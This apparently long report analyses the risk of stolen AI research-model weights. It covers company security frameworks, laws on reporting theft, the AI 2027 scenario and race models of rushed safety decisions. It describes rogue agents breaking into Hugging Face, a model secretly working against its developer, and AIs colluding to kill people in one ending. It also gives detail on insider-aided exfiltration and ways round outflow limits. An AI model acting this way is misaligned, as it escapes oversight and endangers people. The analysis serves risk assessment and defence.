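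Disclosing a security gap is more honest than promising a level of security that the company cannot reach, but it does not make the weights harder to steal. A gap can also become important between two reports. OpenAI's best public model went from below High to High for self-improvement in four months, and an internal model can improve without outsiders noticing.

### OpenAI's controls for High and Critical models

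OpenAI requires the same security controls for every model it rates High, whether for biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement. The controls include several layers of defence, access only for those who need it, approval by more than one person for changes to critical infrastructure, constant monitoring, and regular outside audits. OpenAI bases them partly on general computer security standards. It does not name a RAND level, so outsiders cannot tell whether the controls should stop a criminal syndicate, let alone a state.

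Google DeepMind would move a model from SL2+ to SL3 once it substantially accelerated research. OpenAI has a single list of protections for High models, so a model that becomes good at research gets no extra protection if it was already High for another reason. GPT-6.2 Astra is High for self-improvement, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) notes that it is also High in biology and chemistry and Critical in cybersecurity, so its self-improvement rating probably changed little about how OpenAI protects its weights.

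OpenAI promises to halt development of an automated researcher that reaches the Critical level. It has not yet had to do so, but it applied the equivalent rule to Astra's hacking ability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced a pause that covered only work that did not meet its stricter security requirements. A significant number of training and testing jobs were still on hold on 18 August. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first warning.

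In practice, then, "halt" meant stopping only the work that was not secure enough. That may have been reasonable, since OpenAI was designing the new controls at the same time. On 28 September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

OpenAI may also relax its requirements if another developer releases a model with the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's rule is looser because it accepts security that matches other companies'.

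The three companies would respond differently to a shortfall in security:

| Company | Security for research models | If the company falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | SL3 for substantial acceleration, SL4 for full automation | The risk is not acceptable, unless the company judges its lower security adequate |
| Anthropic | Roughly SL4, as a recommendation to the industry | It has to address the gap in a Risk Report |
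| OpenAI, High | A list of controls with no RAND level | It does not deploy the model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk |
| OpenAI, Critical | Not specified in its framework | It halts further development until it has specified the controls |

### What outside reviewers have found

Outsiders have had little chance to check how well these companies protect their weights. GovAI's reviewer considers version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework an improvement, particularly its added protection against insiders, but criticises the company for relying on its own judgement. Google DeepMind says it will involve outside experts "as needed", but doesn't explain when that would be or what information they would get. It also doesn't say who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. These omissions matter because someone inside the company has to decide whether security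 below the recommended level is adequate.

Anthropic has made a firmer commitment. Its policy requires outside experts to review its Risk Reports in certain circumstances. These experts must have no major conflicts of interest. They see the report with few or no redactions and comment publicly on Anthropic's reasoning and decisions. In February 2026, Anthropic said its models did not yet require such a review, but it was already running pilots.

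Anthropic relies on these reports to disclose shortfalls in its security against theft. If no outsider reviews a report, readers have to trust the company's own account of how well it protects its model weights.

In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, outside experts suggested that the company might already have passed its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). OpenAI had rated its models before Astra no higher than High. If the experts were right, it had been developing a Critical model without the required safeguards. A developer could also underrate an automated researcher, and its security rules would then not take effect until it recognised what the model could do.

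### Legal duties to protect weights and report theft

Some of these voluntary practices have become law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by outsiders or its own staff. This requirement would cover the weights of an automated AI researcher kept for internal use. But the law sets no minimum level of security, and a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

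Californian law also has a large gap in its rules on reporting theft. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign state secretly copied an automated researcher and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under this rule. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, but from January 2027 the act will give large developers only 72 hours to report such incidents.

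The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is stricter about theft. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models. Signatories must state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outside groups other than states. They must make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days, even if nobody has been hurt. But the code does not require SL3 or SL4, and its security commitment does not apply to models less capable than one anyone can download.

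Google DeepMind has a single framework, while Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate documents to meet their legal obligations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers security and incident reporting to outside bodies. OpenAI (2026) says that its older Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements, so a court might not be able to enforce promises that appear only in that older document. With Google DeepMind, a regulator would instead have to prove that the company could not reasonably have considered its security adequate.

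A deadline for reporting a theft also helps only if the developer notices the theft. Google took nineteen months to find Ding's first uploads.

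## The stolen model in the AI 2027 scenario

Nobody has shown publicly that a state has stolen a leading model's weights, so the most detailed account of such a theft is fictional. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story of how AI might come to outperform people at everything. The team, which includes a former OpenAI researcher and a top-ranked forecaster, ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. In the story, China steals an AI research system from an American company in February 2027.

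AI 2027 is a story meant as a forecast. Its authors chose 2027 because they thought it the most likely single year, though their median estimates were somewhat later. Although the story can't prove that a theft will happen, it includes figures for the size of the stolen file, the thief's chips and the speed of research, which can be checked against each other.

### Why China steals Agent-2

In mid-2026, the Chinese company DeepCent is about six months behind its American rival, OpenBrain, and China has about 12% of the world's AI compute. The Chinese government starts merging the country's AI companies into one project and plans to steal OpenBrain's weights. It thinks it may succeed only once, because OpenBrain would tighten its security afterwards. Stealing OpenBrain's current model, Agent-1, would give it a system that makes algorithmic progress about 50% faster. It could wait for a much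 better model, but by then it might no longer be able to break in.

China waits to steal a model, and by January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which is almost as good as the top human experts at research engineering. It is as good at choosing what to study as an OpenBrain scientist at the 25th percentile. Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, which is the speed-up needed to meet Anthropic's threshold of doubled overall progress if compute keeps growing at its usual rate. It therefore satisfies the first of the five conditions, that a capable research system exists, although people still direct its work.

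OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 for its own use. Only about 200 of its researchers and 50 government officials know everything the model can do, but several of those researchers are spying for China, often under coercion. The Chinese leadership orders the theft of the model just after the US government asks OpenBrain for better security.

### How the theft works

The attackers use the login details of an OpenBrain administrator, who may be helping them willingly, under threat or without knowing it. They obtain the encryption keys that protect the model and copy it from about 25 servers at once, taking 4% from each. The model is about 3 terabytes, so each server sends roughly 100 gigabytes, which takes about two minutes at 1 gigabyte a second. The combined rate of 25 gigabytes a second is well within what the data centre can normally send. The active part of the operation takes less than two hours.

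A copy of Agent-1 that monitors network traffic detects an unusual transfer. OpenBrain's leaders tell the White House, which quickly concludes that a state was responsible.

This is lucky for OpenBrain, since *AI 2027* also predicts that the attackers will deceive the live monitoring or switch it off. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, reports a poll in which ten security specialists gave a 47% chance that the US government would discover such a theft within a month. Google took much longer than that to discover Linwei Ding's theft. If OpenBrain had noticed nothing, it would have had no reason to improve its security, and China could have copied the next model too.

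### What happens after the theft

The White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do little immediate damage because China has already moved 40% of its AI compute to a single isolated site. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan. By August, American officials have drawn up plans to take over other companies' data centres for OpenBrain and have asked the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres.

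In September, OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person. OpenBrain's staff find signs that Agent-4 is secretly working against them. A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to stop using it, and those who want to continue point out that DeepCent is only two months behind. The story then splits into two versions, one in which the committee votes 6–4 to continue and one in which it votes 6–4 to stop.

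| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | Makes some quick fixes and lets Agent-4 design its successor | Shuts Agent-4 down and trains a model whose reasoning people can read, which costs it the lead |
| US government | Rejects a pause, although China offers major concessions | Arranges for OpenBrain to buy most of the compute of five American rivals |
| Chinese government | Seeks a pause, then builds up its weapons | Wants a mutual slowdown, then gambles on a quick method of controlling its own AI |
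| Outcome | The two countries' AI systems make a deal with each other and kill almost everyone in 2030 | The American system stays under human control, while the Chinese one betrays its government |

DeepCent uses the stolen Agent-2 to speed up its own research, as a state probably would. China doesn't use it in either ending to make a specialised weapon for criminals or terrorists. The theft causes harm mainly by narrowing the gap between the two companies, which gives OpenBrain's leaders an argument against slowing down.

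AI 2027 does describe a more direct danger. In July 2027, OpenBrain releases a cheaper model, Agent-3-mini, to the public. An outside evaluator trains it on publicly available data about biological weapons, and its instructions for amateurs look alarmingly effective. OpenBrain had removed such data from the training of the larger Agent-3, but anyone can collect it from the internet and train it back in. The government thinks that terrorists with the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. In the scenario, Agent-3-mini's weights would therefore be more dangerous in the hands of terrorists than Agent-2's weights are in the hands of China.

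### Separate levels for weights and secrets

Dean splits RAND's security scale into one scale for weights and one for secrets. A company is at level 3 for weights if it has a 95% chance of stopping RAND's third class of attacker (criminal syndicates and insiders) from copying its best model in under two months. To be at level 3 for secrets, it has to keep the same attacker from getting more than 1 kilobyte of the most important 10 kilobytes (about three pages of plain text) of information from the past month.

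The forecast for OpenBrain shows how much harder secrets are to protect:

| Date | Level for weights | Level for secrets | Staff with access to key secrets | Staff leaking them to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2 | 1 | 1,000 | 5 |
| December 2025 | 2 | 2 | 1,500 | 10 |
| December 2026 | 3 | 2 | 2,000 | 20 |
| April 2027 | 3 | 3 | 300 | 3 |
| August 2027 | 4 | 3 | 200 | 1 |
| December 2027 | 5 | 5 | 100 | 0 |

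The secrets are easier to steal than the weights partly because they are smaller. Dean says that stealing them takes about a million times less data, but the figures given, 1 kilobyte and 2 terabytes, differ by a factor of two billion. The secrets are also in many people's heads and messages, while the weights are on a limited number of servers. OpenBrain's employees go to parties and share homes with people from other AI companies, and some will eventually work for those companies. In 2024, according to the forecast, an amateur might have obtained important secrets by bribing an office cleaner with $5,000.

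Automation makes secrets easier to protect, because a company whose AI does most of the research can deny most of its staff access to them without losing much. In the scenario, OpenBrain cuts the number of people with access from 2,000 to 300 within four months of December 2026.

The estimate of how many employees leak secrets starts at 0.5%, roughly the rate of spies among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project. The ten specialists estimated a 51% chance that 200 top researchers on a US government project would include at least one spy or coerced person, even if the government selected people to avoid this. They estimated a 32% chance for a Chinese project.

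If every researcher is equally likely to be compromised, a 51% chance of at least one spy in a group of 200 implies a 0.36% chance for each person. The chance of at least one spy among 100 people is then 30%. The forecast of no spies by December 2027 is therefore reasonable as a best guess but far from certain. A single spy could easily pass on a kilobyte. In the text of the forecast, Dean expects level 5 for secrets only in 2028.

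In a larger poll in November 2024, 21 of 27 people at an AI security workshop agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading model's weights from a US company before 2030. Seventeen thought that no company would reach SL5 without both government help and either legal pressure or strong incentives. Fifteen doubted that a developer could get there within six months, even with a budget of over $100 billion. The SL5 Task Force hopes to make that timeline possible by doing the slowest work in advance. These polls are small, and people who attend such workshops may worry about theft more than most security specialists do.

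### How a limit on outgoing data buys time

The two-month test is really a test of speed. To copy 2 terabytes in 60 days, a thief has to send data at an average of

2,000,000 megabytes / 5,184,000 seconds = 0.39 megabytes a second,

or about the rate of one streamed film. To pass the test with a model of this size, a developer has to keep secret transfers below that rate.

After the theft of Agent-2, OpenBrain closes most of the fast connections out of its data centres. Its next model, Agent-3, takes up about 10 terabytes, and copying it would now take more than three months, according to a footnote in the PDF edition of AI 2027. Copying 10 terabytes in 90 days requires a rate of 1.3 megabytes a second, and the thieves copied Agent-2 almost 20,000 times as fast.

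A slow theft gives the developer more time to notice it and leaves the thief with an older model. In June 2027, OpenBrain's algorithms are improving at ten times the normal rate, so a model that took three months to copy would be out of date by two and a half years of normal algorithmic progress when the copying finished. And because OpenBrain updates its weights every day, the thief would have to find a saved version that doesn't change during the copying.

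### What defeats the limit

The limit protects a model only while its file is large. AI 2027 predicts that better algorithms will shrink OpenBrain's best model from 10 trillion parameters in early 2027 to 2 trillion by the end of the year. A thief can also take a compressed copy. The table shows how long each version would take to copy at 1.3 megabytes a second. The last column assumes, for illustration, that OpenBrain has a 2% chance of noticing the theft each day.

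| Version | Size | Time to copy | Chance that nobody notices in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-3 at one byte per parameter | 10 TB | 90 days | 16% |
| Agent-3 at half a byte per parameter | 5 TB | 45 days | 40% |
| Model of late 2027 at one byte | 2 TB | 18 days | 70% |
| Model of late 2027 at half a byte | 1 TB | 9 days | 83% |

Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) assumes that OpenBrain runs these models at half a byte per parameter. If so, its servers already hold a working 5-terabyte copy of Agent-3. A thief could take it in 45 days, so OpenBrain would fail the two-month test, although the footnote treats it as passing. To pass, it would have to reduce the possible leak rate to just under 1 megabyte a second, and to about 0.2 megabytes a second by the end of the year.

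OpenBrain also leaves some fast connections open, because data centres that train a model together have to exchange its weights. It encrypts and monitors these connections, but they remain the obvious place to attack.

Public services create a similar weakness. At the 10^13 tokens a day that Chan and colleagues estimated for OpenAI, a company would send out about 40 terabytes of text daily, several times the size of Agent-3. It could not protect its weights with a single company-wide limit on outgoing data, and would need a separate limit for each machine. A limit works better for a model that only the company's own staff use.

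A thief may not need the weights if it can distill the model from stolen records of its work. The security forecast does not cover this kind of distillation. The records are small enough to get past a limit on data transfer that protects the weights. Stealing them would matter most if the model got most of its research skill from reinforcement learning.

### How many copies a thief could run

The scenario is also relevant to the third condition, that the thief can run the stolen system. In August 2027, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI compute, all American companies together have 70%, and China has 10%. In March of that year, OpenBrain used about 6% of its compute to run 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which did as much work as 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed.

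If each thief had a model like Agent-3 and also used 6% of its compute to run it, the numbers would be:

| Holder | Share of the world's compute | Copies | Equivalent number of top human coders |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | 20% | 200,000 | 1.5 million |
| DeepCent | 10% | 100,000 | 750,000 |
| Thief with a tenth of OpenBrain's compute | 2% | 20,000 | 150,000 |
| Thief with a thousandth of OpenBrain's compute | 0.02% | 200 | 1,500 |

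Agent-2, the model China actually steals, is a smaller file, so DeepCent could probably run more copies of it than this.

Even the thief in the third row would have far more coders than any AI company employs, so it would not be short of labour. But OpenBrain's 1.5 million coders make its algorithmic progress only four times as fast, because they have to wait for experiments to test their ideas. In June, the company uses 25% of its compute for experiments, about four times what it uses to run the AI researchers. A thief could run more copies by giving them a larger share of its chips, but it would then have fewer chips for experiments.

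DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's compute and moves at half its pace. If pace is always proportional to compute, a thief with a tenth of OpenBrain's compute would move at a tenth of its pace. If pace is instead proportional to the square root of compute, the thief would move at about a third of OpenBrain's pace. Either way, the thief would keep falling further behind OpenBrain.

DeepCent's chips are also worse on average and come in several types, which are hard to connect efficiently. Its training code is slower and fails more often. Fixing such problems mostly takes effort and testing, so DeepCent gives the job to Agent-2. Within about a month, DeepCent uses its chips almost as efficiently as the American companies use theirs. This seems plausible, given how well GPT-6 Astra writes low-level programs for unfamiliar hardware. A thief who lacks engineers may therefore be better off than one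 who lacks chips, because the stolen model can do much of the engineering.

The victim can interfere with the thief's computers too. Dean estimates that American cyberattacks slow DeepCent by 3% in April 2027, 10% in August and 40% in December, as OpenBrain's models get better at hacking.

A small group would be in a much weaker position. Even a thousandth of OpenBrain's compute in early 2027, equivalent to about 7,000 H100 chips, would cost about $105 million at the $15,000 per chip that Dean forecasts for that year. But one compressed copy of Agent-3 would fit on about 63 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which would cost roughly $1 million at the same price. The group could not compete with OpenBrain, but it could have the model adapt small models to a narrow purpose, which took only one chip at a time in the experiments described earlier. Compute therefore limits a thief who wants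 to build better AI researchers much more than one who wants a single harmful tool.

### How fast stolen weights go out of date

OpenBrain finishes Agent-3 in March 2027, one month after the theft, so the stolen Agent-2 would have been of little use by summer if DeepCent had not improved it. DeepCent trains its copy further, and by August its AI systems speed up its algorithmic progress tenfold, compared with 25-fold at OpenBrain. DeepCent also learns the design of Agent-3 from its last spy.

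The theft helps China cut its lag behind OpenBrain from six months to two, but the gap in ability widens. In mid-2026, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress about 1.5 times as fast, so a six-month gap is worth nine months of normal progress. Between June and August 2027, the speed-up is 10 to 25 times, so a two-month gap is worth 20 to 50 months of normal progress. A government that measured its lead only in calendar months could think China was catching up when it was falling further behind.

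In July, five months after the theft of Agent-2, other American companies release models that approach its capabilities. OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini the same month, and it is better than a typical OpenBrain employee. By then, criminals would gain little from a stolen Agent-2 except the freedom to use it without safeguards.

Real models may keep their value a little longer. In April 2026, forecasters at Sentinel, a group that tracks global risks, expected an openly available model to match Claude Mythos Preview around mid-December, though their range ran from May 2026 to May 2028. Someone who stole Mythos Preview in April could expect about eight months before anyone could download a model that matched it. Sentinel has also given a 73% chance that a Chinese model will reach the level of Claude Fable by March 2027, nine months after Fable 5 came out.

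### Would China steal only one model?

Some critics expected China to steal Agent-3 or Agent-4 too. They pointed out that models could become smaller and easier to compress, which would weaken the limit on outgoing data. One of the scenario's authors agreed that another theft was very plausible and called the decision to leave it out a toss-up. The scenario included only one theft mainly because OpenBrain and the government could quickly make another harder and slower, and because China was only two or three months behind and so had less to gain.

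The second reason is weaker than it looks, because two months is an enormous gap in ability at OpenBrain's speed. The first is stronger, but it depends on OpenBrain having noticed the original theft. In the story, American intelligence agencies are also confident that they would at least know in advance if China were preparing a bigger operation. If they were wrong, China could steal Agent-4 and be nearly level with OpenBrain in September.

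The current version of AI 2027 changes some details of the theft. In the July 2025 edition, the insider's login gives the attackers control of the protected hardware that holds the keys. In the current version, they have to extract the keys through a side channel, meaning indirect signals the hardware gives off as it works. This makes the theft harder but more realistic, because confidential computing is supposed to keep even administrators from reading the keys.

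The older edition also describes the stolen file as 5 trillion parameters stored at "half-precision" in 2.5 terabytes, but at that precision they would take up 10 terabytes. The mistake does not affect the plot, because without a limit on outgoing data, the same 25 servers could send 10 terabytes in under seven minutes.

### The scenario's 2026 and the real one

AI progress has been a little slower than in the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), written by two of the scenario's authors, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that pace had continued, the events of February 2027 would have happened about a year later. *AI 2027 tracker: one year of predictions vs reality* (April 2026) rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and four as behind. The other 22 were still emerging or too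 early to test.

In AI 2027, the AI Futures Project overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025. It explains that it made this estimate before a METR study found that AI tools slowed programmers down. It now thinks the speed-up in late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for the beginning of that year. This matters for the theft because a model that barely speeds up research is hardly worth stealing for that purpose.

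According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the scenario's research, the authors pushed back their expected dates for a superhuman coder during 2025, and two of them moved theirs closer again in early 2026. In November 2026, they said that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. FutureSearch has also compared Claude Mythos Preview to Agent-2. The comparison fits Mythos's hacking ability and restricted release better than its research ability, since Anthropic judged that even the later Mythos 5 had not doubled the company's pace of progress.

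Real models may be ahead of the scenario in hacking ability. Dean expected the best model of December 2026 to succeed at half of the hacking tasks that take a team of five top professionals five hours. GPT-6 Astra's attack on a web browser would probably have taken such a team much longer. OpenAI released a version of that model to the public with safeguards, whereas in the scenario OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself.

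China has also behaved differently from the story, in which it begins to merge its AI companies in mid-2026 and concentrates on stealing weights. The six Chinese companies that US agencies accused of distillation in September 2026 were still separate. Distillation costs less and carries less risk than the theft in the story, which may be one reason why no such theft has come to light. But distillation would not have given China a model like Agent-2, because outsiders could not use Agent-2.

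The security forecast is still dated April 2025. Its estimates of when OpenBrain reaches each level assume that superhuman AI helps protect the company during 2027. If research systems worth stealing arrive before AI good enough to guard them, the developer will have to rely on the defences it has already built.

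## How a theft could rush the decisions of careful developers

Stealing an automated AI researcher could do damage even if the thief never built anything with it, because the theft might frighten the original developer or its government into taking risks they would otherwise avoid. Leopold Aschenbrenner raised this concern in June 2024. Whether he was right depends on how much of the developer's lead a theft would erase and how developers behave when a rival catches up.

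### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner imagined China stealing the weights of an automated researcher just before an intelligence explosion. China could then use them to start its own, even if it had been far behind, and any American lead would vanish. He thought that even a few months' lead in superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could give a country a decisive military advantage, so neither side would dare to slow down. With a lead of one or two years, the United States could spend, say, an extra six months making its systems safe, but he saw no room for safety work if the lead were only one or two months.

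This argument holds only if four things are true. Someone must have built a system that can automate AI research. The thief must be able to use it almost as fast as its owner. Making AI safe must take longer than the time that remains. And the owner must respond by hurrying rather than by stopping, negotiating or carrying on as before.

Developers are closer to building such a system than they were in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes AI that designs its own successor as something still to come. In late November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that models could not yet do this without people but might soon, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The same article reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help; Anthropic's threshold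 for dramatic acceleration is a doubling.

### How much of the lead would disappear

A thief who starts level with the owner will not stay level without a similar number of chips. Suppose the owner of a stolen system could turn it into superintelligence in eight months at full speed, and that the pace of research is proportional to compute. The owner's margin is then the extra time the thief needs:

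| Thief's compute, compared with the owner's | Time the thief needs | Owner's margin |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 months | 32 months |
| 50% | 16 months | 8 months |
| 80% | 10 months | 2 months |
| 100% | 8 months | None |

On these assumptions, the lead shrinks to Aschenbrenner's one or two months only if the thief has at least 80% of the owner's compute. If the pace instead rises with the square root of compute, having half the owner's compute cuts the lead to about three months. Aschenbrenner also thought China might eventually build more data centres than the United States and would be less cautious.

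The owner can only use a lead that it knows it has. If its analysts think the thief needs anywhere from 9 to 40 months to catch up, a government that fears losing will plan for 9. A theft could therefore make the owner act as if most of its lead were gone, even when most of it remains.

### What extra time is worth

Amodei agrees with Aschenbrenner that time matters. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from them. If he is right, the most valuable time for safety work comes late, when a theft would also do the most to reduce the time available.

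Even a few weeks can be useful, though. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. According to The Straits Times, the delay let it move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number is weak evidence of how serious the issues were, but Aschenbrenner went too far in suggesting that a lead of a month or two leaves no room at all.

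### A model of a race to build AI

Whether the owner would hurry depends partly on its incentives. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) provides the standard model of these incentives. Each team in the race has a fixed capability, *x*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

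A safe success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds safely, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.5, the other team has 0.9, both know this, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, its score would be 0.7. The other team could beat that score by setting its safety level just below 0.2. It would then have almost a 20% chance of a safe success, which is better than losing, because a loss is worth nothing to it. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level until the other team can no longer gain by beating its score.

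More generally, if the leader is ahead by Δ, the other team has to go just below a safety level of *s* − Δ to win, and would gain about that much. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when

*s* = Δ / *e*.

With a lead of 0.6 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. If the other team steals enough of the leader's work to raise its own capability to 1.4, the leader still wins, but its lead shrinks to 0.1. It then chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

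| Leader's advantage | Chance of disaster at enmity 1 | Chance of disaster at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |

If complete safety takes a year of work, a lead of 0.6 is about seven months and a lead of 0.1 is about five weeks. The model then supports Aschenbrenner's conclusion, but partly because it assumes that every week of precautions is equally valuable. If the first month of testing catches most of the dangerous flaws, losing the other eleven months would do less harm than the model implies.

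The thief may become more reckless too. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a country that is behind in a race between moderately hostile rivals does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Theft is a way to catch up, so a country that would otherwise have waited could use the technology carelessly after stealing it.

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

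| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing, even about themselves | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 42% |

A team that knows nothing about either side's position would win half the time. If it cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by half a point. But in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, its chance of disaster rises by one point. The gain and the loss cancel out, so it has no reason to cut. When both teams know who is ahead and by how much, the leader takes full precautions if its advantage is large but almost none if it is tiny, and these close races account for most of the danger.

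By this reasoning, a developer that discovers a theft learns that the race is close, and it might have behaved more safely if it had never found out. That is still a poor reason to ignore a break-in, because a developer that doesn't know about one theft can't act to prevent another.

Armstrong and colleagues note that their model would be more realistic if teams had vague information about each other, felt different degrees of enmity, or adjusted their choices over time. The model also leaves out negotiation, sabotage and security. It draws each team's capability independently, whereas a thief's capability depends on what the leader has built. If the thief can keep stealing, the leader cannot lengthen its lead by working faster.

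Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, change a different assumption, and with it the result. In their model, the team with the higher score does not always win. If the scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first team's chance of winning is

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where e is the mathematical constant and *m* measures how decisive a small advantage is. When *m* is 1, an advantage of 0.1 gives a team a 52% chance of winning. When *m* is 20, it gives an 88% chance.

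They find that a race in which both sides know each other's capabilities is usually safer than one in which each side knows only its own. Rivals that discover a wide gap compete less, and this lowers the risk by more than discovering a narrow gap raises it. The result reverses only when a small advantage is highly decisive.

The danger of learning about a theft depends on which of the CSET workshop's scenarios occurs. In an explosion of AI progress, a lead of a few weeks could keep growing, so even a small advantage could be decisive. If bottlenecks slow progress, luck and other resources matter more, and accurate information about rivals would tend to reduce the pressure to race.

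### How people behave in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), volunteers played a similar game in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and earned them a larger immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

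The experiment did not support the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and neither did players' general attitude to risk. When the researchers then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 players, they found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also took more risks, but that effect was weaker and was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses (*p* = 0.048, compared with *p* = 0.113 in the other).

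A developer may therefore react more to a belief that the thief is being reckless than to the loss of its lead. This is tentative, because the researchers found these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and because the players risked only small sums of their own money and did not put anyone else's safety at risk.

Developers do not always speed up when a rival takes something from them. In autumn 2026, Anthropic delayed a model soon after accusing Alibaba of its largest distillation campaign yet. But a developer would lose far more of its lead if a rival stole its automated researcher than if the rival copied its public model's answers.

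### False alarms

In all these models, a team acts on what it believes about its rival, so a developer that wrongly thinks someone has stolen its best system has the same reason to hurry as one that is right.

American scientists working on the atomic bomb feared that Germany was ahead or close behind. Edward Teller wanted the US government to delay while the team checked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that uncertainty about Germany's progress was part of why development took priority over safety. They quote Albert Einstein, who said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

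Aschenbrenner uses the same history to argue for secrecy. Enrico Fermi agreed not to publish his measurements of graphite. German physicists had measured it wrongly and could not check their result against his. They chose to work with heavy water instead, which held back their project. Fermi's silence helped preserve the American lead, though the Americans could not see how large it was because the Germans kept their work secret too.

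An alarm about stolen weights would often be ambiguous. An unusual transfer of data might be a theft or an engineer's backup. A rival's new model might be surprisingly good because of stolen secrets or because of its own research. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a theft in any month, and monitoring catches 80% of thefts but gives a false alarm in 5% of the months without one. Only about 25% of alarms would then be real (0.016 out of 0.065), so a developer that hurried after every alarm would usually be reacting to a false one.

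The reaction to a false alarm can also start a race. If a developer cut its data centres off from the internet and called in the military as a precaution, other countries could think it was preparing to speed up its AI development. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that what one side considers reasonable hedging can seem aggressive to another, and that military planners, scientists and politicians may interpret the same uncertainty differently even within one government.

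### Which decisions would be hurried

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which an American company pauses work on a powerful research system for at least a few months because its safeguards are not ready. While the company is discussing what to do next, a foreign power steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and starts using them to build stronger systems. The company has the same reasons to pause as before, but it now has much more to lose by pausing.

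Five kinds of decision are likely to come under pressure:

| Decision | What haste might leave out | How easily someone could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a new model | Protections against misuse | The developer can end the service but cannot recall tools that customers have built with it |
| Testing | Slow tests, such as checks for deception during long tasks | The developer can test later, if nothing has gone wrong by then |
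| Handing research to AI | People's understanding of each new system | With difficulty, once no one understands the latest one |
| State control of AI companies | Public debate and limits on officials' powers | Slowly |
| Retaliation | Proof of who was responsible | Not at all |

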